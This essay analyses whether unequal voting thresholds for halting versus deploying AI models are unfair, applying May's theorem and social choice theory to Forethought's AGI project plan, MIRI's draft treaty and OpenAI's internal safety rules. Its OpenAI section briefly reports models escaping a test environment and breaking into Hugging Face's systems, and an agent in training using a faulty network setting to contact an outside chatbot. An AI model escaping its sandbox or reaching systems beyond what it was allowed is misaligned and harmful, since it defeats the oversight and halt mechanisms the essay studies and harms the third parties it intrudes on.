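# The neutrality objection to asymmetric voting thresholds for AI pauses and deployments

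## Unequal voting thresholds and the objection that they are not neutral

A direction-dependent threshold is a voting rule that requires more votes for one outcome than for its opposite. Such rules are common in public life. According to Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many*, a history and critique of supermajority rules, sixteen US states require a supermajority (a fixed share of the votes above one half) to raise taxes. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence use unequal thresholds too. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), for example, outlines a project with nine founding countries in which a simple majority would settle most questions, but deploying a model would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The neutrality objection is that unequal thresholds favour one outcome before anyone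 has voted, and so favour the people who want it.

Suppose a nine-member board oversees a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time. Deploying the model, or releasing it for use, takes seven votes, and halting it takes three. The board does not release the model if six members vote to deploy and three to halt, or if three vote to deploy and six to halt. Whether a majority of six wins therefore depends only on which option it supports.

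Under a simple majority, where the alternative with more votes wins, those two votes would have opposite results. On this board, deployment wins only at 9–0, 8–1 and 7–2, and a halt wins at the other seven splits. If all nine members voted by tossing a coin, deployment would win about one time in eleven. Three members can block deployment, which makes them a blocking minority, the smallest group short of half whose votes can prevent a given outcome. Blocking a halt takes seven. In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) prove that if only an exact tie may leave a question open, a rule that lets a small group stop one outcome lets only a large majority stop the opposite one.

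### From a favoured outcome to favoured members

The objection has two steps. First, a higher voting threshold for deployment makes a halt more likely, whatever the merits of the model. Second, some board members want the halt and others do not, so a rule that favours the halt favours the members who want it.

Both steps draw on social choice theory, the formal study of how groups turn individual votes into collective decisions. A voting rule is neutral if it treats the alternatives alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the result. The nine-member board's rule is not neutral, because any three members can halt the model, and a 6–3 vote therefore halts it whichever side has the six. The rule is anonymous, meaning that the result depends on how many members vote each way and not on who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists neutrality and anonymity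 among the four conditions that together single out majority rule, a result known as May's theorem.

A defender of the board can therefore reply that the rule disadvantages nobody, since every member has one vote and every vote counts the same. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, which on the whole defends such rules, gives an example that shows the problem with this reply. Suppose a legislature can pass new spending only with three fifths of the votes. A majority against the spending can block it, but a majority in favour cannot pass it without reaching three fifths. Each legislator has one vote, but a vote against spending counts for more.

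Waldron's *Five to Four*, an essay on why courts decide by majority, treats neutrality between options as a way of being fair to the people who support each of them. Schwartzberg goes further, arguing that a supermajority rule gives more weight to some citizens' judgments than to others' and so fails to treat them with equal respect. *Counting the Many* discusses a 2005 referendum in British Columbia on a new electoral system. The proposal won 57.7 percent of the province-wide vote and carried 77 of 79 districts, but it failed because the government required 60 percent of the province-wide vote. Schwartzberg thinks the proposal's supporters had a fair complaint about the procedure, even though no voter had more than one ballot.

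The claim about people seems to add more to the claim about outcomes when the camps are stable. If members of an AI board changed sides from one model to the next, each would sometimes benefit from the low threshold for halting and sometimes be hurt by it. But if the seats belonged to governments, only some of which hosted large AI companies, the same members might ask for a halt every time. The rule would still formally satisfy anonymity, but everyone could predict which members it would help.

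### Three rules that are easy to confuse

On a nine-member board, requiring seven votes to deploy is equivalent to letting three votes halt, as long as every member votes. The two rules can give different results when a member abstains. Suppose six members vote to deploy, two vote to halt and one abstains. Deployment is one vote short of seven and a halt is one vote short of three, so the board needs a default outcome for when neither option gets enough votes. If the default is a halt, the abstention has the same effect as a vote to halt. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, describes this as a general feature of rules that require a fixed number of votes out of the whole membership, and adds that it lets members help defeat a measure without openly opposing it.

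Nebraska's supreme court has a default of this kind. Five of its seven judges must agree before the court can strike down a statute, so a statute stands even if four judges find it unconstitutional. Waldron does not recommend the rule but calls it "by no means a silly position".

In Nebraska the default outcome is also the status quo, meaning whatever is happening at the time of the vote. This is the usual arrangement, and it is why people tend to describe supermajority rules as conservative. But Goodin and List note that a rule could name any option as the default. Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, likewise observes that supermajority rules need not, as a matter of logic, favor the status quo. Przeworski suggests that a rule could instead name a privileged option and let it win whenever a large enough minority backs it, whether or not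 it is already in force. Under one such rule, abortion law would become stricter unless two thirds objected. Przeworski knew of no real rule like this. Actual supermajority requirements protect whatever arrangements already exist.

The term "supermajority" covers three different rules. Under the one Goodin and List call symmetrical, each alternative needs the same supermajority, and the group chooses neither if neither gets it. The other two are asymmetrical, meaning that one alternative needs a supermajority and the other wins by default. The three rules give these results when the nine-member board votes on training a model.

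| Rule | Training is under way; six vote to halt, three to continue | Training is under way; three vote to halt, six to continue | Training has stopped; six vote to resume, three against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven votes to change whatever is in place | Training continues | Training continues | The halt continues |
| Seven votes to train, otherwise a halt | Training halts | Training halts | The halt continues |
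| Seven votes for either outcome | No decision | No decision | No decision |

The last column explains much of the confusion. A rule that protects the status quo and a rule that protects a halt give opposite results while training is running, but the same result once it has stopped, so at that point an observer couldn't tell which rule the board was using.

The symmetrical rule favours neither side, but it can leave the board undecided while a training run continues. Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* makes the general argument that a group cannot really postpone such a choice, because something happens in the meantime. Goodin and List quote Rae's challenge to the reader to find a way of postponing a decision on the legality of abortion that one could explain to a pregnant woman. If the nine members split six to three under a symmetrical rule and nobody does anything further, training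 goes on, as it would have under a rule that protected the status quo. Goodin and List's remedy is to send undecided questions to a separate procedure, much as a lower court's judgment stands when an appeal court ties. An AI board could do something similar, but the separate procedure would need its own voting rule, and the dispute about neutrality would arise again over that rule.

### What the distinction changes for AI

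Przeworski was writing about legislatures, and Goodin and List about legislatures and juries, but their distinctions also apply to AI. A supermajority requirement favours caution in decisions about release, because a new model stays unreleased if the board does nothing. It can have the opposite effect once training has begun. If a company is already training a model and its board needs seven votes to change course, three members who want to continue can defeat six who want to stop. Someone who asked for a high threshold to slow AI development would then have made it harder to slow. To favour a halt in both situations, the rule has to specify halting as the favoured outcome.

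It may also be unclear what the status quo is. Continuing a training run for another month continues the same activity, but it also produces a more capable system. One member could sincerely describe a vote to continue as a vote for no change, and another could describe it as a vote for a large one. Goodin and List raise a further difficulty about the European Union, which an international board would also face. Existing law may differ between member states, so that there is no single status quo to protect. A rule that names the halt as its default at least does not depend on settling these questions.

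But naming the halt also exposes the rule more directly to the neutrality objection. Someone defending a status-quo rule can say that it favours neither outcome, because it protects training while training is under way and a halt once one is in place. A board cannot use that defence if its founding text names halting as the preferred outcome. Przeworski, however, objects to ordinary supermajority devices partly because they are hidden. For instance, when a bill must pass two differently composed chambers, a bare majority across the two is usually not enough, though no text mentions a supermajority. Przeworski would prefer explicit rules about which issues a group decides by which criteria. A published rule of seven votes to deploy and three to halt is at least explicit, so its critics know what they are objecting to.

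There is a partial precedent for giving a minority the power to change things as well as to block them. Vermeule (2005), in *Submajority Rules*, collects examples: four of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court can take up a case, and one fifth of the members present in either house of Congress can force a recorded vote. Three board members would have a similar power if they could stop a training run that six wanted to continue. Most of Vermeule's examples concern procedure, though, and the four justices who bring a case before the court do not have enough votes to win it. Vermeule defends such rules because they let a minority force a majority to account for itself in public. That defence would fit a board on which three members could demand a pause and a review, after which five could vote to resume. It fits much less well if resuming takes seven votes, because the six could not then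 prevail however well they justified their position.

*More on Supermajority Rules* points out that a breach of neutrality proves only that a rule privileges one decision and that the privilege needs a justification, not that the rule is wrong. The essay compares such a rule to the habits of people who know they overeat and so make it harder for themselves to decide to eat. This comparison helps defenders of unequal thresholds less than it first appears to, because the overeater sets the rule and lives under it, whereas on a divided board the burden falls on the members who want to deploy, and they may never have thought they had a weakness to guard against.

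Goodin and List put the burden of proof on whoever wants unequal thresholds, and ask them to justify both the direction of the bias and its size. Good reasons for making deployment harder than halting would not by themselves explain why deployment should take seven votes rather than six. The criminal trial is the usual example of a bias that most people accept, since the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the defence need not prove innocence. Civil trials do not have this bias, and the more probable story wins. Przeworski and Schwartzberg, both critics of supermajority rules, accept that some departures from neutrality can have good grounds.

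Waldron writes that a decision procedure must give the losing side some reason to accept the result that does not depend on agreeing with it. The six members who voted to deploy and lost to three would need such a reason, and "halting is safer" would not be one if the board disagreed about whether the model was safe. Can reasons that both sides could accept justify the unequal thresholds, or do the thresholds only settle the dispute in advance?

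## Rules for halting and deploying in AI proposals and company practice

A rule can make deployment hard without making halting easy. Forethought's plan for an international project, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and OpenAI's internal rules all make it harder to go ahead, but they differ a good deal on who can stop a training run that has already begun.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

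Forethought models its proposed project to build AGI on Intelsat, an organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Member countries would ban frontier training runs outside the project, so the project's votes would apply to nearly all frontier training in those countries.

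The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each country's votes would depend on its share of ownership. The US would have 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Forethought's proposal would reserve another 10 percent for countries in good standing, roughly those that have agreed not to train frontier models, and sell the remaining 23 percent in stages.

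The US holds 52 percent of the votes, so it can make any simple-majority decision alone. Deploying a model requires two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The same threshold applies to releasing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could copy and run once released. The US alone or any four founders can block either step, and a model stays unreleased if its deployment vote fails. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally, four of them would hold 7.5 percent of the votes.

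Forethought's proposal gives the US a majority to make decisions quick and because the US would probably not join otherwise. It sets a higher bar for major decisions to put "meaningful constraints on US power". One of its main aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. These reasons have little to do with whether a particular model is safe.

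This makes the neutrality objection harder to press in its usual form, because Forethought openly intends the high threshold to favour certain members. It gives the eight allies a protection that their votes alone would not, to offset the 52 percent. But the same reasoning seems to apply equally to training, where the plan gives the allies much less power, because a country could gain a dangerous lead from a model it never released.

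Forethought does not list halting a training run as a major decision. If it counts as an ordinary decision, the US can halt a run alone or keep one going when every other member wants to stop, because the others together have only 48 percent of the votes. Continuing and halting need the same number of votes, so the rule is neutral between them. It is not anonymous, though, because the result depends on how one particular member votes. The project would also follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for building more capable models, which would need two thirds of the votes to pass. The policy could require a pause at some level of capability, but Forethought does not specify its content.

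The smaller founders would also have a physical means of stopping the project, because its data centres would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". That wording leaves unclear whether one founder can act alone. If it can, New Zealand could shut down a run that the other eight wanted to continue. One founder would then be enough to halt, while six would be needed to deploy, which is a far more unequal rule than any in the plan's voting system. The plan does not specify how many founders would have to act together if one is not enough, or include a procedure for switching the data centres back on.

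Forethought's stated purpose for the switches is only to guard against defection by the US, for example if it took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. A founder that used its switch because it thought a training run was unsafe would be stretching that purpose, and the other members would probably object.

Forethought also suggests encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and giving each founder part of the key, so that decrypting them would take two thirds of the founders. The US could then not simply ignore the six-founder requirement, because it could not decrypt the weights without enough founders' parts of the key.

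The encryption may matter more than the voting rule, because the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out the founders' test. The treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, so the eight smaller founders could not block a deployment with their 15 percent. If other countries hold and vote all the remaining equity, the nine founders together have 67 percent, barely enough to deploy without outside support. But companies can buy equity too, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the US would have 52 of the 77 percentage points that still carried votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to deploy a model without any other country's agreement.

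It is also unclear whether the high threshold applies to withdrawing a model as well as deploying one. Forethought's summary lists "deployment decisions" among the major decisions. Withdrawing a model that is already in use could well be a deployment decision, in which case it would take two thirds of the votes and six founders. Four founders could then block the withdrawal of a dangerous model. The draft treaty refers only to "when to deploy a model", which could leave withdrawal to a simple majority, and so to the US.

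Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so it would be unfair to treat these gaps as settled positions. They do show how easily a plan can specify the vote needed for release and leave readers to infer the vote needed for stopping. Forethought writes that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, but it expects that ability to come mainly from having no close competitors, and it says much less about which members could call for a pause.

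### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a treaty that would itself impose a halt, so nobody would have to vote for one. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and developers could do smaller ones freely.

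An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, so no change could pass unless all members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the day-to-day work, and each Council member could veto its decisions.

To loosen a limit, the technical body proposes a higher one, which either government can block, keeping the halt in place. Tightening a limit normally works the same way. But where inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of the chip clusters that the treaty covers, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The clause doesn't restrict this power to tightening, but the power is mainly suited to that, since a delay in loosening a limit would rarely endanger security.

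The Director-General alone can tighten a limit for a month, whereas loosening one requires two governments to agree. After that month, the rule favors the previous limit, which would return if, for example, China wanted to keep the stricter one and the United States did not.

Returning to the old limit would still let the treaty weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after two years what had earlier taken nine times as many. A government that kept vetoing stricter limits would get a weaker treaty without anyone voting to weaken it. This is one reason the treaty also restricts research into algorithms. If those restrictions worked perfectly, the limits would remain as strict in practice, but the emergency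 power suggests that Scher and colleagues don't count on it.

The rules for individual training runs have a similar gap. A run between the two limits needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can block it or demand changes. Once the run has started, the technical body monitors it and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. But the draft gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and it makes no exception for pause orders.

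As drafted, the treaty makes it easy to prevent a run but considerably harder to interrupt one. Suppose a model in a monitored run in the United States begins to show dangerous hacking skills. The technical body orders a pause, and the US government vetoes the order. Read literally, the treaty would let the run continue, even though China could have stopped it from starting. China would have to use the dispute procedure or press for sanctions. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this. Letting pause orders stand for thirty days before a veto could apply, as emergency changes to the limits appear to do, would partly fix the problem.

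The rules are stricter for illegal runs. A country that discovers one above the limits has to halt it. The run can resume only if the technical body approves, and either government can veto that approval.

The defaults vary elsewhere in the treaty. Sales of AI chips between member countries go ahead unless the technical body objects, while sales of chipmaking equipment need the consensus of the Council. Chip factories that inspectors cannot monitor have to stop production. The defaults seem to depend on how much harm Scher and colleagues think a wrong approval could do.

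The proposal gives the US and China so much power on the grounds that no agreement would work without them and neither trusts the other enough to accept being outvoted. Another argument for keeping the Council small is that the treaty would be easier to adapt, since each new member with a veto would make any lasting change harder, in either direction. Other countries could join the Council's discussions by invitation but could not vote, so in this respect the treaty departs from anonymity as much as from neutrality. The case for a low limit is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

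MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty describes how a country could leave a halt it no longer supported. Fundamental changes would need an amendment, which would require consensus on the Council, and members would hold a review conference every three years. A country could also withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year, the other members could act to ensure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. A government that believed the danger had passed, but could not persuade its rival, would therefore have to give up much of the capacity it wanted to use.

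Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a track record of several years in the field of alignment, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend. They leave the details open, so either government could say the conditions remained unmet. Even if nearly every other country wanted to resume, one Council member could keep the ban in force. This would be entrenchment, in which a voting rule protects an outcome after most members have come to oppose it.

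### OpenAI's rules for its own models

The rule closest to the nine-member board comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continued any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. The company is working towards "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

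Senior leaders at OpenAI review each safety case, and any of them can veto the training run, according to 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The reviewers include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. With three reviewers, a run would need all three votes to go ahead, while a single vote could halt it.

A colleague also looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and presents both in a dissent report that the training team must answer. This makes the veto somewhat like the submajority rules that Vermeule defends, because it forces those who want to proceed to explain their reasons to people who may disagree. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expected to revise them.

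A veto inside a company is weaker than it looks, because the company chooses who holds it and has some reason to choose people who will seldom use it. The reviewers also share an employer and probably a wish to see the model finished. In an international body, governments appoint their own representatives, and a country that is outvoted cannot easily replace the member who blocked it. Three against one at OpenAI may therefore matter less than the same numbers in a treaty.

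Alerts during training depend less on who holds the posts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that it was a false alarm. Under the September guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Training therefore halts by default, without a vote, unless someone clears the alert.

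OpenAI applied the same approach on a larger scale that August. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until it had more evidence that the model was aligned. In July, its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework.

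In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combined these rules with those for release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes three stages: research, use by staff and public release. To move to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. If nobody completes the review, the model stays at its current stage.

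OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that carries out halt orders by stopping a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also stops the output if Control Room itself fails. The company's design therefore favors halting, since a technical fault has the same effect as an order to stop.

Those 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided, and the decision can take far longer. On September 20, an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. A low threshold for halting does little good if the people with the power to halt hesitate, which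 is an argument for defaults that take effect when nobody decides.

The published rules for release are less strict about who has to agree. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but the leadership decides when it has done so. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told The Associated Press that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (interview republished in Fortune, 2025). He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

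OpenAI gives individual reviewers a veto over training and the leadership the final say over release, which is nearly the reverse of Forethought's plan. The company's reasons for strict controls during research explain part of the difference. Models at that stage have not finished their safety training or review. Researchers sometimes run them in very large groups, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes math problem. The models also take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. If those reasons are sound, a governing body that controlled only release would leave some of the risk uncontrolled.

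The asymmetry favours caution within the company, but it burdens the company as well as impatient researchers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

That problem of competition motivated the proposals to "pace the frontier" that circulated in the second half of 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the view of Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. In her view, companies could do this by choice or because they have to.

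At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org, notes that the proposal leaves open the exact thresholds and how a developer would pass them. The proposal therefore makes stopping at the limit the default but gives no rule for deciding when to continue. Developers behind the frontier would gain some time, since they would reach the limit later than the leader.

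In a separate policy statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States and compatible approaches abroad. It also supported a California bill on independent safety assessments. Using outside assessors would settle who examines the evidence, but they would still need a way to reach a verdict if they disagreed.

These proposals treat halting and deploying unequally through the burden of proof, and don't specify how many votes a decision needs. This can have the same effect as an unequal voting threshold. Suppose the nine-member board decides by simple majority whether the developer has shown that its model is safe. Five members think the model is probably safe and would deploy it if the choice were theirs, but three of those five don't think the developer has shown that it is safe. The board then votes seven to two against deployment, although a majority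 would have preferred to deploy. Every vote counted equally, but the wording of the question favoured a halt.

The neutrality objection covers this case only if it applies to the burden of proof as well as to vote thresholds. It would then also apply to most safety regulation, because regulators that license medicines or aircraft usually require the manufacturer to show that they are safe.

### The rules side by side

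A comparison needs separate rows for training and release, because the same plan can treat them quite differently. The entries for MIRI's treaty are based on the assumption that a government's veto covers pause orders, and the entries for Forethought on the assumption that halting a training run is an ordinary decision.

| Decision | Needed to go ahead | Needed to halt or block | Default | Whom the rule favours |
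|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, Forethought | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The US alone, or any four founders | No deployment | The US and, through the founders' test, its allies |
| Training, Forethought | The US alone | The US alone; perhaps one founder with a kill switch | Whatever the US chooses | The US |
| Starting a monitored run, Scher and colleagues | Approval from both US and Chinese inspectors | One inspector | No run | Whichever government opposes the run |
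| Pausing a monitored run, Scher and colleagues | One government's veto of the pause | A pause order that neither government vetoes | The run continues | Whichever government wants to continue |
| Frontier reinforcement learning, OpenAI | Every senior reviewer | One reviewer, or an unanswered priority alert | Halt | The more cautious reviewers |
| Public release, OpenAI | The leadership, after expert advice | The leadership; the board's committee can request a delay | No release | The leadership |

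## What May's theorem proves about unequal thresholds

The formal basis of the neutrality objection is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth O. May published in *Econometrica* in 1952. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* lists four conditions that a rule for choosing between two alternatives might satisfy, and proves that only simple majority satisfies them all. A rule that requires seven of a board's nine votes to deploy a model must therefore violate at least one. Neither May nor the theorists who later extended his result had AI in mind, so using the theorem against a pause rule is a new application.

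### The four conditions

*Kenneth O. May*, a set of lecture slides (Hansen 2009), keeps May's original notation. In a group of n members, member i's vote, Dᵢ, is 1 for deploying, −1 for halting and 0 for abstaining (May used 0 for indifference). The voting rule is a function f that takes all the votes and returns 1 for deployment, −1 for a halt or 0 for a tie. Simple majority returns 1 if more members vote to deploy than to halt, −1 if more vote to halt than to deploy, and 0 if the two sides are equal.

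| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | f has exactly one value for every list of votes | However the members vote, the rule gives one result, which may be a tie |
| Anonymity | f keeps its value when any two votes trade places | Only the number of votes each way matters |
| Neutrality | f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ) | Reversing every vote reverses the result |
| Positive responsiveness | If f is 0 or 1 and a single Dᵢ rises, f is then 1 | Extra support breaks a tie and never hurts the winner |

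Without positive responsiveness, the other conditions would allow some very strange rules. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, gives the example of minority rule, which treats members alike and alternatives alike but picks whichever alternative has fewer supporters.

### The proof

The proof is short, and a board of nine is enough to show how it works.

Anonymity means that any two members could swap ballots without changing the result, so the result depends only on how many members vote to deploy, how many vote to halt and how many abstain.

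Suppose four members vote to deploy, four vote to halt and one abstains, and deployment wins. If every member reversed their vote, there would still be four votes each way and one abstention, so by anonymity deployment would win again. But by neutrality, reversing every vote must reverse the result, so halting would win. The same contradiction rules out a win for halting in the original vote, so an even split must be a tie.

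Next, let the member who abstained vote to deploy. Positive responsiveness breaks the tie, so deployment wins 5–4. For a 6–3 vote, start from another tie, with three members on each side and three abstaining, and let the abstainers vote to deploy one at a time. The first vote makes deployment win, and the other two cannot reverse that result. Any lead for deployment can be built from an even split in this way, so deployment wins whenever it has more votes.

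Finally, neutrality means that reversing all the votes reverses the result, so halting wins whenever it has more votes. The rule is therefore simple majority in every case. Simple majority also meets the four conditions, as is easy to check, which completes the proof.

A nine-member board where nobody may abstain cannot split evenly, so the argument cannot start from a tie. Grossi (2021) gives a version of May's theorem for this case in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*. It requires the rule always to pick a single winner, and replaces positive responsiveness with monotonicity, the weaker condition that more support never turns a winning alternative into a losing one. Suppose such a rule halts a model when six members want to deploy it and three do not. By neutrality, it must deploy a model when three want to deploy it and six do not. If three of those six then changed their minds in favour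 of deploying, the model would go from deployed to halted. Monotonicity forbids this, so the rule must deploy the model when six members want to deploy it.

### The condition that the board gives up

When everyone votes, the rule of seven to deploy and three to halt violates neutrality but satisfies May's other three conditions. It always gives a result, the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote, and extra votes for deploying never make deployment less likely.

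The rule keeps positive responsiveness, though a supermajority requirement may sound unresponsive, because one vote can still decide the matter. The result changes when votes for deploying rise from six to seven, whereas under simple majority it changes when they rise from four to five. Hansen's example of a rule that violates only neutrality is a two-thirds rule that treats an exact two-to-one split as a tie. With nine members, that rule gives the same results as seven-to-deploy except at 6–3, which is a tie that one more vote for deploying would break.

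Hansen also gives, for each of the other conditions, a rule that breaks only that condition. Counting one member's vote twice breaks anonymity. Requiring unanimity for either alternative, and otherwise declaring a tie, breaks positive responsiveness. These examples show that neutrality does not follow from the other conditions, so someone who defends unequal thresholds isn't committed to giving some members more votes or to ignoring what members want.

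Goodin and List prove which voting rules remain if a board gives up both neutrality and positive responsiveness. If everyone votes, any rule that ignores who cast which vote and never penalizes an alternative for gaining support amounts to a pair of thresholds, one for each alternative. On a nine-member board, simple majority is the pair 5 and 5. A board that wants a different rule has to choose another pair, and not every pair works.

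### How two thresholds fit together

Suppose deploying requires d votes, halting requires h, and each of the n members votes for one or the other. If x members vote to deploy, n − x vote to halt. Deployment passes if x is at least d. A halt passes if n − x is at least h, or equivalently if x is at most n − h.

A halt needs h votes, so it passes when at most n − h of the n members vote for deployment. For exactly one motion to pass at every split, the deployment threshold, d, must be one more than n − h, so d + h = n + 1. With nine members, the thresholds must add up to ten, as 7 and 3 do. If the sum is larger than n + 1, the difference is the number of splits at which neither motion passes. If it is smaller, the difference is the number at which both pass.

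| Votes to deploy and to halt | Sum | Neither passes at (deploy–halt) | Both pass at (deploy–halt) | Neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | – | – | Yes |
| 7 and 3 | 10 | – | – | No |
| 7 and 5 | 12 | 6–3, 5–4 | – | No |
| 7 and 7 | 14 | 6–3, 5–4, 4–5, 3–6 | – | Yes |
| 5 and 3 | 8 | – | 6–3, 5–4 | No |

Some existing AI rules fit this arithmetic. OpenAI's veto over training runs has thresholds of 3 and 1 when there are three reviewers, and the inspectors' approval of monitored runs in MIRI's draft treaty has thresholds of 2 and 1. Lasting changes to the treaty's training limits do not fit, because raising a limit and lowering it both take two votes out of two. Those thresholds add up to 4, which is one too many for two voters, so the old limit stays if the governments disagree.

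Many people would probably choose 7 and 5 as a cautious rule, since it requires a supermajority of seven to deploy and a simple majority of five to halt. But when five or six members want to deploy, neither threshold is met and the status quo continues. At 6–3, an unreleased model stays unreleased, while a model already in use stays in use. The same applies to training. Five members can stop a run, but if one of them later changes their mind, the five who now want to resume need two more votes. Under 7 and 3, a 6–3 vote means a halt regardless of the status quo.

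With thresholds of 5 to deploy and 3 to halt, a nine-member board can approve and halt the same model. Six members can pass a motion to deploy it while the other three pass a motion to halt it. The board then needs a rule for which motion prevails. If the halt prevails, deployment succeeds only when fewer than three members object, so it takes seven votes and the thresholds are in effect 7 and 3. If deployment prevails, a halt takes five votes and the rule is simple majority. If the latest motion prevails, each side can keep undoing the other's decision. So if a charter allows deployment by simple majority and also lets any three members order a halt, at least one of those powers is weaker than it appears. The two powers are compatible only if they do different things, for example if three members can order a month-long review and five can decide what happens afterwards.

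*Liquid Democracy* (Christoff and Grossi, 2016), a study of voting systems in which people can delegate their votes, excludes such conflicts by definition. Its rules set thresholds as shares of the votes cast, and the shares needed to accept and to reject a proposal must add up to more than one. This condition allows thresholds of seven ninths and three ninths but rules out five ninths and three ninths.

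Thresholds set as shares of the votes cast also work better than fixed numbers when members abstain. Suppose deployment needs seven votes and a halt needs three, and four of the nine members abstain. Deployment is then impossible, and a halt needs three of the five votes cast. Under shares of seven ninths and three ninths, rounded up, deployment would need four of the five votes and a halt would need two, so exactly one motion would pass. With fixed thresholds of five for deployment and three for a halt, both motions can pass when all nine members vote, but exactly one passes when two abstain.

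### Goodin and List's trilemma

Goodin and List show that a voting rule can have any two of these properties but not all three: a veto for some group smaller than half, neutrality, and no ties except when the votes split evenly. A designer might try to avoid the neutrality objection by giving both sides the same protection, so that three members could block a deployment and three could also block a halt. That rule would have the first two properties, so it would produce ties on some uneven votes.

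The board of nine illustrates the reason. Suppose three members can block deployment. If the rule is neutral, three can also block a halt. If six members then vote to deploy and three vote to halt, the three block deployment and the six block the halt. Neither motion passes, even though twice as many members voted to deploy as to halt.

Simple majority therefore gives up the minority veto. An asymmetrical supermajority rule, such as seven votes to deploy and otherwise a halt, gives up neutrality. A symmetrical supermajority rule, such as seven votes for either outcome, can deadlock. Requiring seven votes to deploy and five to halt does worse than any of these on the trilemma's terms, because it gives three members a veto over deployment but has unequal thresholds and can also deadlock. Its advantage is that a minority cannot impose a halt.

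Goodin and List suggest that a group first ask whether any minority should have a veto at all, and then whether there is reason to favour one alternative. On an AI board, the answer to the first question can be yes and the second no. A small country might deserve protection from a large one, even if there is no reason to protect it only when it wants a halt. In that case the symmetrical rule seems to be the fair one, provided the board can tolerate the deadlocks.

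### What a symmetrical rule would mean for an AI board

A rule that requires seven of nine votes to decide either way would often deadlock. If the members voted by tossing coins, it would deadlock 82 percent of the time. Real members who look at the same evidence should agree more often than that, but a board is most likely to divide over the models for which people want a careful rule.

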